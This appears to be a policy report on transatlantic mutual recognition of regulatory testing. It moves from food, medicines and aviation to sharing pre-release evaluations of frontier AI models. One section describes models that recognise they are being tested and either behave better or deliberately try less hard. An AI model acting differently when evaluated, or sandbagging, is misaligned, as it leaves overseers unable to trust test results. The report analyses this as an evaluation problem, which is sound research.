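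In 2002 the United States asked the EU to approve four rinses. European scientists largely agreed that the rinses were safe. A 2005 opinion of the European Food Safety Authority, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2015), said that the substances, used as described, present no "risk to public health", although they do not replace good hygiene. In 2008 the Authority found no published data on whether the rinses make bacteria more resistant. Two other committees thought the environmental risk appeared low but wanted more data.

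At a summit in May 2008 the Commission promised to propose a change. The proposal would have allowed a single rinse, on whole carcasses only, followed by clean water and with a label for shoppers. The American government thought even this too restrictive. The European Parliament urged the Commission by 526 votes to 27 to withdraw the plan. The committee of national representatives, whose votes were weighted by country, voted against it by 316 to none, with 29 abstentions. Agriculture ministers rejected it by the same margin that December.

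The United States filed a WTO complaint in January 2009, days before George W. Bush left office. The WTO established a panel in November, but no panelists were ever appointed, so there was no ruling. USTR's *Certain Measures Affecting Poultry Meat and Poultry Meat Products* still lists the case as pending. American poultry exports to the 15 countries that were EU members in 1997 fell from nearly 38,000 tonnes a year before the ban to under 9,000 in 2011, and most of the 2011 shipments were probably bound for other countries. By some estimates, the lost sales were $200 million to $300 million a year.

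Under an equivalence test, the EU would have asked whether rinsed American chicken reached shops with levels of dangerous bacteria no higher than those on European chicken. It was not clear that European chicken would have done better. In 2012 the European Food Safety Authority criticised the EU's own meat inspections for failing to detect and control two of the main bacteria, *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*. But the ministers had rejected a method of production. In its resolution, Parliament cited consumers' expectations and their fragile confidence in food after earlier scandals, and comparing bacteria would not have settled those concerns.

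The medicines regulators never faced a vote like this. Few Europeans know who inspects American drug factories, and recognising the FDA's inspections did not require anyone to accept medicines made in a way they disliked.

### Animal products, organic food and shellfish

Equivalence has worked for other foods, usually with limits. Under the 1999 veterinary agreement, officials decided, product by product, which of the exporter's hygiene rules for animal products met the importer's level of protection. Citing a 2005 review by the US Department of Agriculture, Young notes that the United States accepted many more European measures than the EU accepted American ones. The agreement did not resolve the dispute over poultry rinses.

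Since 2012 the United States and the European Union have accepted each other's organic certificates, except where their rules differed on antibiotics. At the time, American organic growers could use antibiotics against a disease of apple and pear trees, so apples and pears sold to Europe needed proof that none had been used. European organic farmers could treat sick animals with antibiotics, so meat and milk sold to America needed similar proof. These exceptions let the rest of the organic trade go ahead without either side changing its rules.

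Trade in live shellfish such as oysters and mussels resumed in 2022 after a break of more than a decade. The first agreement covered only producers in Massachusetts, Washington state, Spain and the Netherlands, because officials had checked the controls there. As with medicines, they could start with the authorities they had checked and add others later.

### Aviation after the 737 MAX

Under the transatlantic aviation agreement, in force since 2011, the authority where an aircraft is designed does most of the certification, and the other side accepts most of its findings. Young notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only gradually accepted that it could rely on the authorities in every EU country. Meanwhile, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was reviewing less and less of what the FAA had approved.

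Control software on Boeing's 737 MAX could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. This contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Airport Technology. Investigations found that the FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees and had not fully understood how the software worked.

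EASA barred the 737 MAX from European airspace on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded it. BloombergQuint's *Europe Says 737 Max Won't Fly Until Its Design Review Complete* described this as a break with convention, since other regulators usually followed the authority that had certified the aircraft. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself, with no delegation to the FAA. It also reviewed other safety-critical systems, including some that the bilateral agreement had left to the Americans. Its director, Patrick Ky, admitted that this demand was not popular with the Americans, according to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). EASA also wanted a full explanation of both accidents and proper training for pilots.

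Ky said a regulator could not repeat all the analysis that manufacturers produce, but "everything that is safety-critical has to be seen and validated by us".

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA proposed its own conditions the same month, calling its review "objective and independent" but noting that it had worked closely with the FAA and Boeing. It gave final approval on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Its conditions differed slightly from the American ones. For instance, European pilots could switch off a distracting false stall warning, and at first they could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision landings.

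Two days earlier, members of the European Parliament had questioned Ky about whether EASA was independent of the FAA, Aviation Today (2021) reported. Ky replied that EASA had stopped the trend towards less involvement and would examine future American designs more closely. The National reported that the same would apply to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft.

Neither side left the agreement. It allows different degrees of review, so EASA was able to take back the most safety-critical work and keep accepting the rest. If the only choices had been to accept every American certificate or none, the accidents might have ended recognition altogether.

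### What recognition needs

Mutual recognition is easier when both sides check for the same thing. Medicines inspectors on both sides of the Atlantic apply nearly the same manufacturing standards. In 2004 the EU and the United States were able to agree that their marine equipment rules were equivalent because both had already aligned them through the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Even so, reaching that agreement took more than four years, as talks had begun in September 1999 (European Commission, 2003).

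Mutual recognition does not always require a shared standard, however. The radio and boat annexes worked because an American body could test against the European rule, whatever the American rule was. Recognition of tests mainly requires a standard precise enough that two competent testers would usually reach the same result. Similar rules are not always enough. During the trade treaty talks of 2013 to 2016, analysts found that European and American car safety rules had largely equivalent effects but differed in important areas, and the attempt to recognise them as equivalent failed.

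Regulators also have to trust the testers they rely on. The FDA observed European audits for years before it recognised any European inspectorate. The FCC did not need to know European laboratories as well, because their tests were simpler and mistakes were less dangerous. But a good record can also make a regulator careless. EASA trusted the FAA partly because American certification had been reliable for decades, but that record was little evidence that the new software on the 737 MAX was safe.

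Even when officials trust each other, courts can strike down what they agree. In 2000 and 2016 the EU and the United States agreed on terms for sending Europeans' personal data to American companies. The EU's Court of Justice struck down both arrangements, chiefly because American security agencies could obtain the data without protections equivalent to Europe's. A third arrangement took effect in 2023.

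Regulators also need to see the evidence behind a certificate. The FDA could not have relied on European reports with the trade secrets blacked out, and three pages from an unfamiliar authority were of little use to it. In the first hormone case, by contrast, the EU never saw the confidential studies of MGA. But access helps only if regulators use it. Before the MAX accidents, EASA largely left the flight control software to the FAA, although it could have examined it more closely.

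Recognition can work while the public is fighting over the rule itself, although the poultry case suggests otherwise. The EU accepted American certificates for hormone-free beef throughout the dispute over hormones. The organic agreement was also reached during the quarrels over hormones and modified crops, both of which organic farmers on either side avoid. In these cases, the certificate confirmed that the exporter had met the rule that European consumers cared about. The Congressional Research Service thought the EU would probably accept American poultry too if processors left out the rinse. A public quarrel over a rule therefore prevents equivalence, which requires the importer to accept the disputed practice, but is much less of an obstacle to recognising tests.

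Agencies also need a reason to want the arrangement. Young finds that transatlantic cooperation has worked best when regulators saw a benefit and took the lead, as they did with medicines and aircraft. OSHA already had enough laboratories without European ones, while the FDA had too few people to inspect thousands of foreign factories. That motive can outlast a political dispute. The FDA finished assessing Europe's veterinary inspectors in May 2026, while the US government was threatening European exporters with tariffs.

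## Sharing and accepting tests of frontier AI models

The medicines agreement works partly because inspectors on both sides of the Atlantic look for much the same faults. Several governments now test frontier AI models before release, and the EU and the United States could save effort by relying on each other's results. Whether this is feasible depends largely on how the tests work, because two careful teams often get different results from the same model.

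### How a test before release works

A pre-deployment evaluation checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. The developer lets testers send the model questions, usually through an API and often for only a few days or weeks. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. If the developer keeps training the model afterwards, the result applies to a version that the public will not use.

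Testers then try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They write instructions, connect the model to tools such as a command line, and set how long it can work and how many attempts it gets. A dangerous model can look harmless if it lacks a tool or runs out of time.

Testers use different tests for different dangers. In biology, they may ask the model questions that normally take an expert to answer, or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. In hacking, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a small computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Someone then has to turn the test records into a score and decide how worrying it is. Anyone can check whether the model found the hidden text, but judging whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) handled a customer's data properly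 is harder, and testers often have another AI model grade the records.

Teams can make different choices at any of these stages. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of solving a task on each attempt, and testers let it try ten times. A team that reports the average will publish a score of 20%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a team that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds will publish about 89%. Both scores are correct, but the lower one describes what an ordinary user would experience and the higher one what a patient attacker could get.

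Refusals cause similar trouble. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100, fails 50 and refuses 20, it scores 50% by OpenAI's method and 30% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose the more cautious method, but a foreign regulator who saw only the score would not know which method produced it.

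### Who tests models now

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. When it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also renegotiated its older agreements to match the administration's AI policy. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In July, NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also stops foreign laboratories from repeating the test.

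The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, has more than 100 technical staff. The government put £100 million into the taskforce from which it grew, while Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the British institute's American counterpart, the predecessor of CAISI. *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), counts 16 models that the British institute had tested by March 2025. The institute tested one of them, OpenAI's o1, jointly with its American counterpart before release.

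Neither CAISI nor the British institute can compel a developer to cooperate. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic gave the British institute no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then days later committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers also agree to different things with different governments. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes adversarial testing with CAISI, and work with the British institute that extends to how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations.

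The AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack, but far less testing experience. By March 2025 it had not carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser, whom it has since hired. That year the Commission advertised contracts worth about 9 million euros for outside specialists to help its small evaluation unit with tests.

The Office's enforcement has so far consisted of asking developers questions. Mätzler notes that in August, developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked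 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

Many governments have set up AI safety offices before developing the ability to test models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a review of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying companies' claims.

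### What happened when governments tested the same model

CAISI, the British institute and the AI Office all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI had dropped the word from its name six months earlier.

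The United States has stayed in the network on its own terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI can still compare methods with the AI Office, but these aims would not reassure a European official who had to rely on CAISI's verdict about an American company.

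The members' joint tests are the best evidence on whether one government could use another's results. In three of the comparisons, testers scored the same model on the same tasks:

| Year | Task | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | School maths problems | Singapore 89.9%, UK 94.8%, US 96.4% |
| 2024 | Reading comprehension, with some unanswerable questions | UK 73.3, Singapore 77.5, US 82.7 (out of 100) |
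| 2026 | Office and customer service tasks, completed correctly and without mishandling data | Singapore 58.3%, South Korea 35.0% |

The two tests from 2024 used Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains why the teams' scores differed. For the maths problems, the three teams shared their code and logs and found that their software read the model's answers differently and cut them off at different lengths. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% once they had fixed this. The reading scores differed because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent longer improving the model's instructions. Those scores needed no correction because each was right for the effort behind it.

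A larger exercise, for the Paris summit of February 2025, covered two models in ten languages and compared an AI judge with human graders. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report that the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer.

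Legal differences also caused problems. One question tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that copyright in Eliot's work ended in Canada in 2016. The poem's copyright ended in the United States in the 1990s but lasts in the EU until the end of 2035, so a helpful answer that passes the test under US law could fail it under EU law.

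The July 2025 exercise is the most relevant to transatlantic cooperation because the AI Office ran tests itself. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, alongside Britain and Australia. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not list the United States as a participant, although the testers used software that CAISI had written to run Cybench, a collection of 40 professional-level hacking tasks.

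The three teams agreed on common settings for two open models, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes mattered less than the teams expected. Neither new instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), added almost no successes. But raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered one model's average score on the other, easier set of tasks by 39%.

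Faults in the test itself were a bigger problem. Signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or dead connections, appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A regulator who received only the final score would have taken some of these failures as evidence that the models were bad at hacking.

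The Singaporean and South Korean institutes went further in June 2026, and each built its own test environment for three AI agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve everyday tasks, such as welcoming new employees without passing on a colleague's passwords. The two teams agreed on the tasks and marking criteria and used the same AI judge. The table shows one agent's scores on the six tasks Singapore designed, with 60 runs in each country.

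A gap of 23 points is larger than chance would normally produce in that many runs. The two institutes agreed that this agent hardly ever mishandled data but disagreed on whether it finished the job. On that measure alone, it ranked first of the three agents in Singapore and last in South Korea.

These results suggest that governments can reproduce each other's scores when they share code, settings and full records, and often can't when each builds its own test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what network members agree on, including that evaluators should state their aims, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give the uncertainty in their results. The members had not settled how much detail to share when it might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They finished their first guidance document on good practice in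 July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance helps testers understand each other, but it does not set a standard that a model can pass or fail.

### Article 39 and the other legal routes

EU member states authorise organisations, called notified bodies, to certify products. Article 39 of the AI Act lets a body outside the EU do the same work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The EU and the United States tried this kind of mutual recognition in 1998.

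Article 39 of the EU AI Act does not cover general-purpose models. Notified bodies certify only a minority of high-risk AI systems, mainly some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. A frontier model needs no certificate. Its developer evaluates it and the Commission supervises, so an American testing laboratory would have no frontier models to certify even if the EU and the United States signed an agreement. Article 39 might one day help an American body that tests AI for medical scanners, though the medical device annex to the 1998 EU-US mutual recognition agreement never worked.

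The Commission could use foreign results in other ways. It could appoint American or British outside experts under Article 92, but they would work for the Commission, not pass on their own governments' findings. The Code of Practice also asks signatories, with exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. A developer could include a CAISI result in its report to the AI Office, which could decide how much weight to give it. This requires no treaty and is the closest thing to recognition that current law allows.

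Direct exchange between the agencies is harder. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with the regulators of countries that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Thurnherr and colleagues stress that the British institute, unlike the AI Office, is not a regulator. CAISI isn't one either, so it is doubtful whether the clause covers either body. US federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. To share such information, CAISI would need a statute like the FDA's or each developer's consent.

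### Which conditions for recognition hold

Mutual recognition worked for radios, medicines and aircraft when agencies wanted it, trusted each other's testers, could see the evidence and knew precisely enough what they were testing. Some of these conditions hold for AI evaluations.

The AI Office has reason to want American results, since its evaluation unit of 36 people can't thoroughly test every major model. CAISI needs European results less, because most of the important developers are American and already work with it. In return for American results, the EU can offer documents and incident reports, which it has the legal power to demand and US federal agencies don't.

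American and EU tests both cover hacking and weapons, but the EU is also concerned about other risks, such as manipulation. The two sides could still reach an agreement. Just as the FDA relies on Slovak inspectors for only some medicines, the AI Office could accept American hacking tests and do its own work on manipulation.

Precision is a much greater obstacle. Laboratories check a radio's stray signals against a numerical limit set in a standard. No government has said how many Cybench tasks a model may solve before it is too dangerous to release, and developers set their own thresholds. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why engineering methods are hard to transfer. Engineers specify what an aircraft should do and then check that it does, whereas developers discover a model's abilities after training it, often with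 no agreed right answer to compare against. Suppliers can also change models without telling the businesses that use them, so a test result goes out of date sooner than a factory inspection. Hacking tests come closest to the required precision, because a model either breaks in or doesn't.

Trust between testers has begun to grow. The joint exercises are a little like the audits that FDA staff observed in Europe, but nobody has yet examined an AI institute against anything like the 78 indicators the EU used for medicines inspectorates. The AI Office has run hacking tests with the British institute but so far not with CAISI. Europeans also have reason to ask how independent CAISI is, because the Commerce Secretary has made it the industry's main contact in government and it depends on developers' goodwill for access. The FAA was also close to Boeing, which it supervised, before the 737 MAX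 crashes.

Access to the evidence is the condition most clearly unmet. CAISI may keep the important part of a test result on a classified system, especially if the result concerns weapons. The EU and the United States have had an agreement since 2007 to protect each other's classified information, but the agency that classified a result would still have to approve its release, and AI Office staff would need security clearances.

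Even then, the Commission might not be able to use the result. If it ordered a model off the market, the developer could challenge the order in the EU's courts, and the Commission would have to defend its reasons. In 2013 the Court of Justice ruled against EU sanctions on Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as a supporter of terrorism, because the EU had no evidence for the allegations it had adopted. A withdrawal order based on a secret American test could fail for the same reason.

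Political quarrels over the EU's digital laws will probably matter less, judging by the certificates for organic food and hormone-free beef. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans to present cooperation to Washington as work on cybersecurity or catastrophic risk, because "AI safety" has become a partisan phrase in the United States. This advice is sensible for tests of hacking but of little use for tests of manipulation, where the two sides disagree about more than what to call the work.

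### When the model can tell that it is a test

Drug inspectors sometimes arrive unannounced so that a factory can't tidy up first. AI testers can't easily do the same, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. Baek and colleagues found agents that behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation, and Seah and colleagues recommend realistic tasks and tools partly to make this less likely. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether leading models could tell if records of AI conversations and tasks came from a test or from real use. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

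A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, or try less hard at a dangerous task. This probably distorts tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent hides its mistakes, more than tests of ability. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it thought the network was real, but honest behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of how the model would act for a real customer.

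Regulators generally gain confidence when two laboratories get the same result, but that agreement is weaker evidence if the model recognises both tests, because two governments could both find no problems and both be wrong. Testers can make their environments more realistic, study the model's internal workings for signs that it has noticed the test, and keep checking its behaviour after release. None of these methods is yet reliable enough for one government to accept another's finding that a model is well behaved.

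### Should one government accept another's evaluation?

The best argument for the EU accepting American tests is that the American government has more expertise. It has decades of secret knowledge about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and can judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one. The AI Office would struggle to hire people who know as much, and asking European specialists to repeat the work would spread dangerous information more widely. Developers also often give testers only a short time with a model, so if several governments each tested it separately, they would delay its release or, more likely, get less time each.

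A second test can catch mistakes in the first. If two teams each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. The advantage shrinks if they use the same tasks, tools and judge, because they will tend to miss the same things. Shared software made the joint tests easier to compare, but it could also lead every government to miss the same dangers. Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of results as an option for the British institute and the AI Office. They also suggest that the two bodies interpret the same evaluation separately where the method is uncertain.

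Another objection is that sharing findings could reduce CAISI's access to models. Developers let CAISI test unreleased models with the safeguards off because CAISI can't punish them. If the findings went straight to the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines, a developer might leave the voluntary programme or offer a less revealing version of its model. American officials would be reluctant to risk that, and to give the EU evidence against an American company during a trade dispute. Sharing would be easier if the developer passed on the results itself. The AI Office could also use its existing powers to demand them, although the developer might reply that CAISI's terms or secrecy rules forbid it.

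The AI Office can treat good and bad results differently. If CAISI shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, European testers can repeat the attack from the records and confirm the finding even if they distrust CAISI's motives. If CAISI reports that it found nothing, the reliability of that result depends on how hard its staff tried and whether the model performed as well as it could. A sensible AI Office would therefore act quickly on a foreign warning and, after a foreign all-clear, run fewer tests of its own but still run some.

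## Standing dialogues and joint bodies: from trade talks to AI diplomacy

Before CAISI and the AI Office could rely on each other's tests, their staff would need to meet regularly and compare methods. Governments call this a regulatory dialogue, in which officials exchange information and sometimes run joint projects, but neither side gives up its power to decide. Britain and Norway agreed on one for AI on 12 November 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, will share good practice on testing and knowledge of advanced models' risks. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, so either government could stop at any time.

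Europe and the United States have held standing dialogues since the 1990s. One view is that these collapse when governments change, because no law requires them to continue. A more hopeful view is that agencies may keep talking even if politicians stop meeting.

### The dialogues before the trade treaty

In 1995 the EU and the United States adopted the New Transatlantic Agenda, a joint political programme. In the same period they encouraged separate dialogues among business leaders, consumer groups, trade unions and environmental groups. The business leaders pressed successfully for the 1998 agreement on mutual recognition. The environmental groups suspended their dialogue in 2000 because money they expected from the American government did not arrive.

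Regulators began formal cooperation in 1997 with a joint statement on the principles of good regulation, according to *Reframing and Energizing Transatlantic Regulatory Cooperation* (Chase, 2021). Chase, a former American diplomat who favours closer cooperation, recalls that American regulators disliked the early meetings because trade officials ran them. The regulators did not think foreign exporters' interests were relevant to their work. In 2005 the two sides moved the discussions to a new forum, led by the White House office that reviews regulations and the Commission's central secretariat.

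In 2007 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, proposed a transatlantic free trade agreement. The United States and the European Union instead created the Transatlantic Economic Council, which put a deputy national security adviser from the White House and a European commissioner in charge of settling old regulatory differences. The council absorbed the 2005 forum.

The Council's supporters credited it with a change in accounting rules. In November 2007 the American stock market regulator stopped requiring foreign companies that used international accounting standards to restate their results under American ones. But the regulator had published its plan in 2005, before the Council existed, so the Council can at most have helped keep the change on schedule. On poultry rinses, where regulators had no such plan, the Council got a promise from the Commission in 2008, but the member states voted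 the proposal down.

The Council kept meeting after Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush in 2009. It became less active after November 2011, when leaders set up a separate group to study a full trade treaty.

### Why the treaty talks failed

When negotiations on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) began in the summer of 2013, tariffs between the EU and the US were already low. A study for the European Commission forecast that an ambitious treaty would add about 0.5% to the EU's economy, with up to 80% of the gains coming from lower regulatory and administrative costs and more open services and public contracts. If the negotiators had left regulation out, they would therefore have lost most of the gains they had promised.

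Some of the trouble came from ordinary bargaining. In Chase's account, the Americans made a low first offer on tariffs and the Europeans held back on services in response. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance, which began days before the launch, did more lasting damage. In March 2014 the European Parliament warned that it might refuse its consent to a treaty unless mass surveillance stopped.

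Chase thinks the most important cause was Europeans' fear that the treaty would weaken their rules on food and other products. American politicians had given them grounds for this fear. In February 2013 the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate committee responsible for trade wrote that congressional support depended largely on better access for American farm goods, and named the EU's restrictions on hormone-treated beef, modified crops and poultry rinses. The Commission repeatedly promised that the laws on hormones and modified crops would not change. When Greenpeace published leaked negotiating texts in May 2016, the two sides were still far apart on food. The Americans had asked for changes, but the record does not show that the EU agreed to any, and nobody can know what it would have conceded in a final bargain.

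Chase thinks the fear was unfounded, because imports must always obey the importing country's law and elected politicians would not vote to weaken protections that their citizens want. The point about imports doesn't address the critics' fear that the treaty would change the law itself. The point about politicians is better, since national governments had rejected the Commission's own proposal on poultry.

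The treaty would also have let foreign investors claim damages from governments before arbitration tribunals. These tribunals cannot strike down a law, but campaigners argued that the threat of a large claim would discourage governments from passing one. They could point to claims by the tobacco company Philip Morris against Australia over plain cigarette packets and by the Swedish energy company Vattenfall against Germany over its exit from nuclear power. When the Commission asked for views on the tribunals in 2014, it received nearly 150,000 replies. Most were hostile and came through campaign groups' websites. The EU then proposed a permanent investment court, which the Americans did not accept.

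In early 2015 the EU also proposed a joint Regulatory Cooperation Body, which would have reviewed planned rules on both sides and suggested where regulators could work together. It would have had no power to adopt laws, but campaigners still opposed it, arguing that it would give American officials and companies an early chance to delay European rules. Similar bodies had met for years with hardly any public attention, so campaigners probably objected to this one because it would have been part of a trade deal.

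Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said in August 2016 that the talks had in effect failed. The last negotiating round took place that October, a month before Donald Trump won the presidency.

### The Trade and Technology Council and its AI work

Chase's main lesson from TTIP is that governments should keep trade bargaining and regulatory cooperation apart. President Biden and the EU's leaders largely did so in June 2021, when they launched the Trade and Technology Council. Its agenda covered ten areas, seven on technology and three on trade, and excluded food safety and the legal dispute over sending Europeans' data to America. Senior American cabinet members and European commissioners met six times between September 2021 and April 2024.

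In December 2022 the Council published a joint roadmap on AI, under which officials were to agree on common terms, coordinate their work in international standards bodies, and track new risks. They published a list of 65 terms at the Council's meeting the following May. At that meeting Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, promised a draft code of conduct for AI developers within weeks. That work moved to the G7, in which the EU also takes part, and the G7 published a voluntary code in October 2023. In 2025, after the Council had stopped meeting, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development began publishing companies' reports on how they follow the code.

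At their last meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, the two sides made the promise that came closest to testing frontier models. The EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) would work together on tools for evaluating them, according to Trend News Agency. Vestager said the work would also cover benchmarks, methods and how to interpret each side's rules. The two offices held a technical dialogue in Washington that July. By early December 2026 they had not published a joint test of any model.

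Participants also credited the Council for how quickly Europe and the United States restricted exports to Russia in February 2022, because its export controls working group had already introduced the right officials to each other. This is plausible, although the invasion would surely have brought them together anyway.

The Council did much less to keep the two sides from surprising each other. In August 2022, during the Council's second year, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, whose subsidies for electric cars excluded those assembled in Europe. European governments complained that nobody had consulted them. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Calcara and Meyers (2026) find that coordination was limited even under Biden. They judge that the January 2025 rule on AI chips, which treated some EU countries as closer allies than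 others, was probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations over AI.

The Trump administration did not revive the Council. It negotiated tariffs directly with the Commission and reached the Turnberry deal in July 2025.

### The proposals of 2026

The proposals for international AI bodies in 2026 came mostly from countries with few frontier developers. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

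Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, signed at the launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The signatories promised very little, since they agreed only to explore an institution, not to join it. Verification would be the hardest part to deliver, because inspectors would need access to companies that are mostly in the United States and China.

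Canada wants a smaller body, and sooner. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with foreign counterparts by late September, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026). On 3 December he told reporters that something had to be in place very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the AI Act fully also asked them to back the Canadian plan, which Uuk calls a Technology Stability Board.

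The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, created that board in 2009 after the financial crisis. Its charter imposes no legal obligations. Central banks and regulators agree on recommendations there, then apply them at home with their own legal powers. The EU could apply an AI board's recommendations the same way, through its AI Office. CAISI has no such powers, so American officials could agree to a recommendation but only ask companies to follow it.

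Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four points on which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants agreement. People must be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

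The G20 includes the United States and China, which gives it an advantage over any group without them. But it works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or reduce it to general phrases. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's expertise, which Britain can provide whatever the G20 decides.

On 9 November, governments, researchers and several of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). EU law already places similar duties on these companies.

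### American resistance and the midterm elections

The Trump administration has rejected global AI rules. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that it opposed any push to regulate AI during the UN General Assembly in September. At talks in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

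The administration does want an international body of its own. Pax Silica, an alliance it announced in December 2025, aims to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, such as chips. By April 2026 Sweden and Greece were the only EU members that had joined. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes an American plan to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact, which members were due to endorse in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries objected to vague definitions and to the language on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and feared the pact would limit their freedom to regulate. Opponents of TTIP's cooperation body had the same fear about European rules, but this time governments raised it.

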